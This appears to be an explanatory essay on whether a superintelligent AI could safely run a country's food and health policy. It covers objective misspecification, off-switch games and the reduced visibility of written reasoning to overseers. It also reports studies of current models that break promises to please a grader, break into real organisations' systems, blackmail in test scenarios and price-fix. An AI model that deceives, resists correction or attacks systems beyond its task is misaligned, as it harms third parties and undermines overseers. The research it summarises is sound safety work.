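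Both men were writing about people. The Chinese officials who exaggerated their harvests before the famine were responding to this kind of pressure, and the American hospitals that ranked patients by predicted spending used a proxy that understated how sick Black patients were. But human institutions seldom pursue a target fully, because staff get bored, ignore instructions or quietly make exceptions. A superintelligent planner could remove most of that slack.

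### When an incomplete objective makes people worse off

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an incomplete objective does lasting damage. In its model, a person values several features of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. An AI receives an objective that includes only some of these features, and it keeps raising its score as far as it can. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the person's welfare eventually falls below any given level, whichever features the objective includes and whatever method the AI uses. This happens because taking resources from an omitted feature doesn't lower the AI's score, and the AI can always use those resources to raise its score a little more.

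The proof requires two main conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which is roughly what happens when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the one before. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough to do serious harm.

Suppose a planner divides 90 units of resources among food, health and personal freedom. People's true welfare is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, but the planner's objective leaves out the term for freedom.

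| Food | Health | Freedom | Planner's score | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 70 | 4.61 | 8.85 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 6.80 | 10.20 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 7.38 | 9.68 |
| 44 | 44 | 2 | 7.57 | 8.26 |

The planner's score goes up in every row, and an auditor who checked only food and health would report steady progress. At first people gain too, because they were short of both, and their welfare is highest with 30 units each of food, health and freedom. By the third row, one more unit of food adds about 0.025 to their welfare, while losing a unit of freedom lowers it by about 0.1. Once freedom drops below roughly 3.8 units, they are worse off than at the start. The planner's score is highest when no freedom is left, but true welfare falls without limit as freedom approaches zero.

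In this example, leaving freedom out of the objective matters much more than getting its exact weight wrong. If the objective counted freedom at only a tenth of its true weight, the planner would settle on about 43, 43 and 4, for a welfare of 8.97, which is poor but slightly better than the start. A rule that freedom may never fall below 10 units would do better, since the planner would stop at the third row. Designers who have thought of freedom can therefore protect it fairly easily. The theorem is a worry because nobody has a complete list of what people value, and a long list that misses one item still meets the theorem's conditions.

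Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. One is to have the AI leave every unmentioned feature unchanged, which prevents this kind of harm. In the 90-unit example it would also prevent any improvement, because freedom would have to stay at 70 and the remaining 20 units are already best split 10 and 10 between food and health. A more promising remedy is for people to keep revising the objective so that it always counts whatever they have least of. In the example, they would ask for food and health until all three amounts reached 30, then tell the planner to stop. This is certain to help only if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere when they revise its objective. After a permanent handover, people would depend entirely on the AI to meet the last condition.

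### Over-optimised reward models

Developers of chatbots often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes too far. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised language models to score well on those.

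The true reward rose and then fell. In a method called best-of-n, the language model writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If *d* is the distance between the chosen answers and the model's original behaviour, the true reward followed *d*(α − β*d*), where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true reward therefore peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and his colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, *d*(α − β log *d*), which rises and falls over a longer distance.

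Not every imperfect proxy produces such a decline. If a proxy equals the true value plus well-behaved random error, part of the highest score is luck. When the error varies as much as the true value does, only half of the apparent gain is real, but choosing a higher-scoring option still helps on average. The falling curves show that the small reward models had worse faults than random error of this kind. Perhaps a proxy that works for ordinary answers stops working for the strange ones that heavy optimisation finds.

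True reward peaked higher with larger reward models and more data. A language model with five times as many parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance from its starting point as the smaller one, and the gap between its proxy score and true reward was about the same, although Gao and colleagues had expected it to over-optimise much faster. This is some evidence against assuming that a more capable system always exploits its proxy more, though both language models were small even by the standards of 2022.

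*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of data to the theory. In their model, the possible gain grows with the square root of either the distance the AI may move from its starting behaviour or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to build the proxy, whichever is smaller. Once the data are the limit, optimising harder brings no further gain and risks a decline. More data help very slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain possible with a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. In the paper's tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent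 of the variation in the results.

In all these experiments, a decline meant that another model rated a chatbot's answers as worse. The results are little evidence of how badly a planner would treat people, but they show that the rise and fall in the 90-unit example also happens in trained systems, where nobody deliberately left anything out. If Aouad and colleagues are right, more computing power alone would not prevent the fall, because the AI would need more information about what people want.

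### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information that might be for a very capable AI. It considers objectives that reward only outcomes and that designers fix before the AI learns about the world. An incompetent agent is fairly safe with almost any such objective; a robot with an untrained neural network falls over. A superintelligent agent can bring about outcomes that nobody has imagined, and most possible outcomes are terrible.

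A safe objective therefore has to identify a good outcome and a great many alternatives, since any particular outcome may be unattainable for the AI. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective needs roughly a million times the information needed to identify a single safe outcome. Marklund and colleagues think that a real objective would need an impossibly large amount of information.

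One example of the danger is a hypothetical AI that runs the software of an electricity grid. Its objective is to minimise power cuts while ensuring that the code passes safety tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because sensors detect a hazard and shut down part of the grid, so the AI makes the sensors less sensitive. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes, much as some coding agents have altered the tests used to grade them. Power cuts become rarer, but the risk of a catastrophic one grows. Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but they could not list every trick in advance.

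The same mathematics also gives a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law. Even an objective that contains very little information can improve on the starting point if the AI's capability is limited by the right amount. In the 90-unit example, a planner too weak to get past the second row would do only good, and it would take a more capable one to do the damage.

The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues assumes that the value of one outcome cannot be inferred from the value of any other. That is unrealistic, since anyone who learns that people hated one famine can infer that they would hate another. The researchers also analyse a version in which similar outcomes have the same value, and argue that the requirement stays huge, but this conclusion depends on similar outcomes being attainable or unattainable together. The model also rules out any improvement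 in the objective as the AI learns about the world, yet a superintelligence would presumably have read nearly everything people have written about their own wishes.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

A superintelligence would very probably know what its designers meant, as many people reply, and it would correctly predict that people would hate the split of 44, 44 and 2. But the planner acts on its objective, so knowing people's wishes changes its decisions only if the objective gives those wishes some weight. A swindler likewise understands what his victims want and uses that knowledge to rob them.

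In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he named the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as for ending hunger. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist both in theory and in the physical world.

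The main philosophical objection is that moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them. On this view, a superintelligence would understand ethics better than any human, so it would come to care about people's freedom whatever objective its designers had given it. Bostrom answers with David Hume's view that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. He adds that even if Hume was wrong, a strong enough desire could outweigh a moral belief, and an AI might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at making plans.

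The suggestion about a missing faculty is less convincing for a superintelligence, which would presumably be good at moral philosophy too and so unlikely to lack an understanding that ordinary people have. But this objection assumes that moral truths exist and that understanding them is enough to make an agent act on them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, and many people do things they agree are wrong. An AI that did follow moral truth might also conclude that people's own wishes deserve little weight, which is not what supporters of the aim premise have in mind.

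Another objection is that minds may not have fixed final goals that govern everything they do. Human goals often change without anyone deciding to change them. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, *bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), points out that Bostrom assumes only that somebody could build an AI with stable and overriding goals. He also allows exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

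For the aim premise, the most important limit of the orthogonality thesis is that it concerns only what is possible. Bostrom says so, and adds that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice. Developers train models on human writing and then on human judgements, rather than choosing their goals at random from all possible ones. This training teaches a model what people mean and rewards it for acting accordingly, which may make good aims far more likely than the thesis alone would suggest. It may also teach a model to seek the reward itself, which researchers have seen happen. The thesis refutes the claim that enough intelligence guarantees good aims, but only evidence about actual systems can show how likely bad aims are.

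Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, suggests that mistakes would be hard to correct. An agent with almost any final goal has a reason to stay in operation and to keep that goal, since it will achieve less of it if someone switches the agent off or changes the goal. Suppose people living with the split of 44, 44 and 2 want to add freedom to the planner's objective. The planner would then move to 30, 30 and 30, which scores 6.80 on its present objective, down from 7.57. A planner able to foresee this would have a reason to prevent the change, even if it fully understood why people wanted it.

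### The off-switch game

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the point about self-preservation by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. He proposes building AI that aims to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are. Such a system would treat what people do, including reaching for its off switch, as evidence of what they want.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned the idea into a simple game. Russell was one of them. A robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only probabilities. It has three choices:

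- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth the average of *U*, written E[*U*].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A rational human lets it go ahead if *U* is positive and switches it off if *U* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

Waiting keeps all the good cases and avoids all the bad ones, so it is never worse than the other choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether *U* is positive or negative.

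Suppose an AI is considering whether to close village clinics and build one large hospital. It puts a 60 per cent chance on the change being worth 10 to the villagers and a 40 per cent chance on its being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the villagers know which is true and the AI lets them decide, they will switch it off if the change would harm them, so the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. An AI that wants what is good for the villagers would therefore defer to them even without a separate rule of obedience, because they know something that it does not.

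### When an uncertain AI would stop deferring

The result changes if the villagers make mistakes. If they choose wrongly 30 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 3, still more than the 2 from acting at once. At 40 per cent the two are equal, and if the villagers are wrong more often than that, the AI does better to act without waiting. If the AI is instead 95 per cent sure that the hospital is a good idea, acting at once is worth 9, and waiting is better only if the villagers are wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the AI should defer only to people who are wrong less often than it expects to be itself, and a superintelligence might seldom meet such people.

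Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch. They also show that an AI whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² has an incentive to wait equal to σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*, where *r* is how strongly the human's decision responds to the true value of the action and *c* is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. The AI is therefore more willing to defer when it is more uncertain, and less willing when it has a confident opinion. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, with an imperfectly rational human, an AI will keep its off switch only if the AI is uncertain.

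Designers can't solve this by making the AI permanently unsure of everything. An AI that is less confident than its evidence justifies makes worse decisions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A planner in charge of food and health policy would have a very large number of possible actions.

The game also makes the human the AI's only source of information about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources might disable its switch, learn her preferences from those sources, and only then decide what to do. A superintelligence with access to everyone's messages and medical records would have many other sources.

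Uncertainty does not protect people if the AI starts with the wrong beliefs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Ryan Carey's argument that an AI which is badly wrong about what people value, or about how rational they are, may resist correction even if its designers followed Russell's approach. The AI in the clinic example would resist correction if it wrongly believed that the villagers' objections were mostly confusion. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning, or might value it and still not learn people's actual preferences.

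The difficulty most specific to superintelligence is that the AI will know things that people don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that an AI which knows everything the human knows never needs to defer, even if the human is perfectly rational and the AI shares her goals completely. When each knows something the other doesn't, the AI's best policy may be to defer only some of the time.

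They show this with an example in which a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

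If the AI always asks first, the woman does best to refuse on version 1.0, where agreeing gives −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it gives +2. Refusing gives 0 and she has each version half the time, so her overall average is 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The AI has no bad motive for going ahead without her permission, and she is better off on average because it does.

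Garber and colleagues also found that two seemingly sensible remedies, giving the human more information and giving the AI less, can each make the AI defer less often in some games. Their results assume that asking the human takes no time or other resources, and they credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the original theorem needs this assumption too. A planner that made millions of decisions a day would use people's time and other resources if it asked about each one.

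Researchers have since made some practical progress with the approach. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, an assistant that helps people in the video game Minecraft while working out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals they have. A wrong guess only spoils a building in the game, and the player can see what the assistant is doing. An AI that ran a health service using knowledge its overseers lacked could do more damage with a wrong guess, and its actions would be harder to follow.

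Others have tried to make AIs defer without relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of objectives, including one that penalises the AI for interfering with its off switch, and proves that they make an AI defer in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. An AI that always deferred would give up the benefit of acting on what only it knows. In the file example, the woman would get an average of 1 instead of 1.75. With a superintelligence in charge of food and medicine, the loss could be far larger, and people would have to decide whether being able to correct the AI's objective was worth it.

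## How current AI models behave when given goals

Current AI models understand instructions well and mostly follow them. But in 2026 researchers found that a version of an OpenAI model broke its promises when it expected a reward for doing so, and that four of Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' computers during what was supposed to be an exercise. Anthropic has also found that teaching a model why some actions are wrong can improve its behaviour in situations the training didn't cover. These results are more direct evidence about the aim premise than the theory is, because they show what aims present training methods produce.

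### Following the developer or the grader

In much of a model's reinforcement learning, an automatic program called a grader scores its work. A model that tries to do what its developers intend will behave just like one that tries to get a high score, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found a way to tell the two apart (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

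Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, to give them opposite beliefs about the grader. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders wanted the task finished. The documents never described how an AI behaves, so neither copy could imitate an example. If each copy then does what the grader in its documents rewards, the model is following the grader rather than its developers.

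The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
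|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the late version expected to benefit from honesty, it kept its promises more often than the early version did. An inspector who saw only those runs would have thought training had made the model more honest. In one run the researchers picked out, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leaders count any broken commitment as a failure, decided to finish the task anyway, and described its plan as "explicit deception".

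A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, had a similar result. Other tests involved trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The versions differed much less when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leaders, so training seems to have increased the grader's influence in particular.

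Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders, and in most cases it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please. They also tried it on two models whose training by Redwood Research had taught them to cheat on programming tests. Both followed the grader more than the original models did. In one, the grader's average influence on a choice of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

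This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model that follows its grader, but little evidence of how common such models are. All the o3 versions came from a single training run, most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and on two of the four main sets of tasks the increase was small or uncertain. These versions also lacked the safety training that companies give models before release. Still, a government would have to train or select a welfare AI by some measure of success. If the government rewarded a falling hunger rate, a model like the late o3 might feed people while inspectors checked the figures carefully, but falsify the figures if it predicted that doing so would score just as well.

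### Pursuing a task at other people's expense

Anthropic describes the four break-ins in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each exercise, testers asked a model to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. They told the model it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and the models worked without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's public products.

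In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security firms that examine new software. The model used one firm's leaked credentials to enter that firm's live database. In its written reasoning, the model generally described the internet it had reached as a simulation.

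Anthropic doubts that the model had good reason to think so. It separately showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence the model had received, and they judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the same about only 1 per cent. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so when it had a task to finish.

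Anthropic then restarted the run from earlier points and changed what the model saw. When it added stronger signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the program, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model still acted against outside systems in about 45 per cent of runs, the same as before. When a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model dropped its original plan every time, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. Reminding the model which systems the task covered made it stop at once in 90 per cent of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had seen, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more steps since.

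Asking the model about the harm did not help much. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of its answers, and in 27 per cent when the question described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted possible harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent. In July, Anthropic had reported that the models seemed to attack real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It now says that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. An official who asked a welfare AI whether its policy was hurting anyone would have the same difficulty getting a reliable answer.

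Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise because its name was similar to the fictional company's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of this run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the task, and none tried to hide what it was doing. The models harmed people because they gave people too little weight compared with the task, much as a planner harms people when its objective leaves out something they value. A welfare AI told to shorten a hospital waiting list might similarly dismiss deaths among patients it had removed from the list as data errors. Human officials also ignore unwelcome evidence, as those who ran Robodebt did.

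Later models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how often they would harm a real company. All these findings come from the company that made the models. It has also asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

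### Teaching a model why

The most encouraging evidence for the aim premise comes from attempts to train models in values. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in three kinds of invented scenario. In one, an AI that is about to be shut down learns that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and can blackmail him. In another, it can sabotage research, and in the third, it can frame somebody for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved.

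| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | about 3% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | close to 0% |

The advice conversations differed greatly from the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Yet they worked as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times as large. They also improved the model's behaviour in a broader automated check, where the test-like scenarios had helped little. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this step, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of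 the time.

In one experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not written with blackmail in mind. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This matters for welfare because no developer can train an AI on every decision it will face. An AI choosing between two hungry districts would need values that carry over from its training, and Kutasov and colleagues show that some training in values does carry over. But they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about larger ones. They also don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if the rest of its training rewarded cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company even though Anthropic has used the methods in all its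 production models since Opus 4.5.

Serious problems remain after training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Jack Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, thinks developers increasingly need such research to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Kutasov and colleagues also found limits to how far good behaviour carried over. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, as if some of its good behaviour belonged to a character it was playing. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

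A model that expresses good values in one setting may not act on them in another. In a simulated business, for instance, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical, and made excuses for doing so.

### How models value people's lives

An AI that distributed medicine or food would have to weigh some people's lives against others'. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer from models' choices how they do this. They gave pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 to 23 models and made each model choose the outcome it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model tended to pick whichever came first.

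They then gave each outcome *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If these values predict a model's choices well, the choices fit a single ranking. The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models also went round in circles, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

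To compare how models value lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied both the number of people and their country. For each country they fitted the formula *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *U* is the value of *N* lives and *a* and *b* are constants. By this calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American ones. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

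The ratio of ten to one depends on how much weight the model gives to the number of people saved as well as to nationality, so it doesn't necessarily show extreme prejudice. If two countries have the same *a*, and their values of *b* differ by *d*, the exchange rate is *e* to the power *d*/*a*. Suppose *d* is 0.5. If *a* is also 0.5, one life in the favoured country is worth about 2.7 in the other. If *a* is 0.22, which means the model gives less weight to the number of people saved, the same preference between countries gives a ratio of about ten. A planner that hardly distinguished between saving one person and saving ten would also be dangerous, but its developers would have to correct a different fault from national prejudice.

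A more basic objection is that the question forced the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally across countries when it could give a neutral answer, but ranked some countries above others when it couldn't. This makes the ranking look much less like a settled conviction, though not meaningless, because a model with no preference would favour each country about half the time. A slight but consistent tendency to favour one nationality would matter in a hospital with one dose and two patients, where there is no neutral option either.

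*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that how models rank countries also depends on the context in which people use them. This is compatible with the orderly choices that Mazeika and colleagues found, because a model can answer consistently within one format and still change its answers when the format changes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the same method as Mazeika and colleagues to seven newer models, and the fitted values correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. As the study's title suggests, however, such preferences do not necessarily drive what a model does.

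If a model had a stable bias, auditors could measure it and developers could try to train it away. Mazeika and colleagues report reducing political bias by training a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. An unstable bias is harder to deal with. An auditor might find that a model treats everyone equally, but a ministry using it with different instructions might get a different result. Whoever wrote the instructions could change whose lives counted for more without noticing.

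Models are also inconsistent about what a particular person wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied programs that ask a language model how much someone would pay for things and then choose on that person's behalf. If the model estimates that a woman would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a blanket, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to exchange the blanket for the lamp. The researchers conclude that no single set of values can faithfully summarise the models' answers to such questions. An AI that relied on these estimates to decide what a poor family needs could reach a different decision if it framed the question differently.

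### Best performance and consistent performance

A good average score can hide inconsistency. Suppose a model decides 97 per cent of benefit claims correctly on a single try, but only 86 per cent correctly every time when testers repeat each claim in slightly different words. Then about one claim in seven sometimes goes wrong, and two people in the same position could get different decisions. Another model with the same average might always get the same 3 per cent of claims wrong. Auditors could find and correct those errors more easily.

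This kind of inconsistency is a realistic worry because models' choices between countries changed with the format and setting of the question. Formulas like those in Paul Meehl's comparisons don't have this problem.

Good conduct can be unreliable too. In one of the four incidents, an unreleased Anthropic research model broke into other people's accounts, then stopped immediately when it realised the accounts were real. Its decision to stop may have been luck rather than evidence of good values, because when Anthropic replayed the run from earlier points, the model usually carried on with the attack.

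### From current models to a superintelligence

Some people who study these failures closely still think well of current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls most of them "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want and what a typical human would want, each after learning more and thinking everything through, he would probably pick Claude, though he finds it a close call. He is still very worried about future models.

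Both opinions are reasonable on this evidence. The failures show that a model can understand what people want and still not act on it, but not that aims get worse as models become more capable. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow, because companies are using more reinforcement learning and models are getting better at recognising their own situation. But Anthropic's newer models explain away inconvenient evidence less often than its older ones, probably because the company changed how it trains them. The aims of a superintelligence would depend heavily on training methods that may not exist yet.

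The percentages in these studies do not predict how often a superintelligence would do harm. Researchers measured them in specific model versions, often in situations designed to elicit harmful behavior. None of those models controlled a country's food supply or could prevent people from correcting the model, so these experiments could not show what the models would do with such power.

Tests may also become less informative as models improve. A model that cares about people and one that aims only for a good score will both do well on a test if they can tell what the testers are looking for. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether their method would still work on a model that noticed its beliefs had been altered. Reading a model's written reasoning may also help less, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing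 its reasoning down. Existing tests have already missed serious problems. Anthropic had seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in its models before the break-ins, but its pre-release tests did not show how far Mythos 5 would go.

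## How much a good track record could prove

A superintelligence would start without the long record that human institutions have. It could perhaps earn trust the way a new doctor does. People would give it a little authority, watch the results and give it more if nothing went wrong. A few months might be enough to show that an AI schedules hospital appointments better than clerks do. It would take far longer to show that an AI in charge of a country's food and medicine won't cause the kind of disaster that happens once in a century or two.

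### The rule of three

After *n* independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death could still have a death rate of up to 3 per cent.

If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the failure rate were any higher, *n* straight successes would occur less than one time in 20.

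### When a handover would pay

Suppose welfare is 100 units a year under human institutions and would be 130 under an AI. In each year of the AI's rule, there is a chance *p* that welfare collapses to zero and never recovers. People discount future welfare at a yearly rate *r*. At 2 per cent, a unit of welfare a century from now counts about a seventh as much as a unit today.

A steady 100 units a year is then worth 100/*r* in total. The AI's 130 units a year are worth 130/(*r* + *p*), because a yearly chance *p* of losing everything lowers the expected value of the future just as discounting does. The handover has the higher expected value if 130/(*r* + *p*) is greater than 100/*r*, which simplifies to *p* < 0.3*r*. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the risk of collapse must be below 0.6 per cent a year.

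By the rule of three, a clean record alone would need 3/0.006 = 500 years to show that. Even 0.6 per cent is not a strict standard, since a country that ran this risk every year would have a 45 per cent chance of collapse within a century. Other assumptions give different answers:

| Assumption changed | Highest acceptable risk per year | Clean years needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 500 |
| Discount rate of 1% | 0.3% | 1,000 |
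| Discount rate of 5% | 1.5% | 200 |
| The AI doubles welfare to 200 | 2% | 150 |
| Welfare collapses to 50 instead of zero | 1.2% | 250 |
| Human institutions also have a 0.5% yearly risk of permanent collapse | 1.25% | 240 |
| Welfare is zero for ten years, then human institutions resume at 100 | 3.3% | 90 |

Letting people recover changes the acceptable risk the most. If they could return to human institutions after ten terrible years, they could accept more than five times the risk. This is an argument for delegation over a permanent handover.

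A big enough gain also shortens the track record needed. If the AI raised welfare tenfold, a risk of 18 per cent a year would be acceptable under the formula, and about 17 clean years would be enough. But at that risk, the collapse would more likely than not come within four years. Few people would risk everybody's food supply on those odds, so expected welfare is probably not the only thing they care about. The discount rate is also disputable. Anyone who counts the welfare of distant generations equally has a rate near zero, and could accept almost no risk from the AI unless human institutions might also collapse.

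Demanding 95 per cent confidence is also a choice. After *n* years without a collapse, someone who started out treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance of one in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2), which falls below 0.6 per cent once *n* reaches 165. People seldom rely on a record alone. Engineers trust a new bridge before anyone has driven across it because they understand steel and can calculate the loads. If researchers understood an AI's aims equally well, a much shorter record would be enough, but they don't yet.

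### Many trials instead of many years

A government could gather evidence faster by running trials side by side. If an AI ran 50 provinces for ten years without a collapse, its record would cover 500 province-years. But the rule of three requires independent trials, and copies of one system share training and flaws. If a flaw would make every copy fail in the same year, 50 provinces are no more informative than one, and ten clean years are compatible with a risk of collapse of up to 26 per cent a year.

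Provincial trials also wouldn't measure *p* in the calculation, which is the chance of the worst kind of failure, one that nobody can repair. If an AI ruined one province, the national government could send food and take back control, so the trial would only show how often the AI makes mistakes that somebody else can repair.

### Self-driving cars

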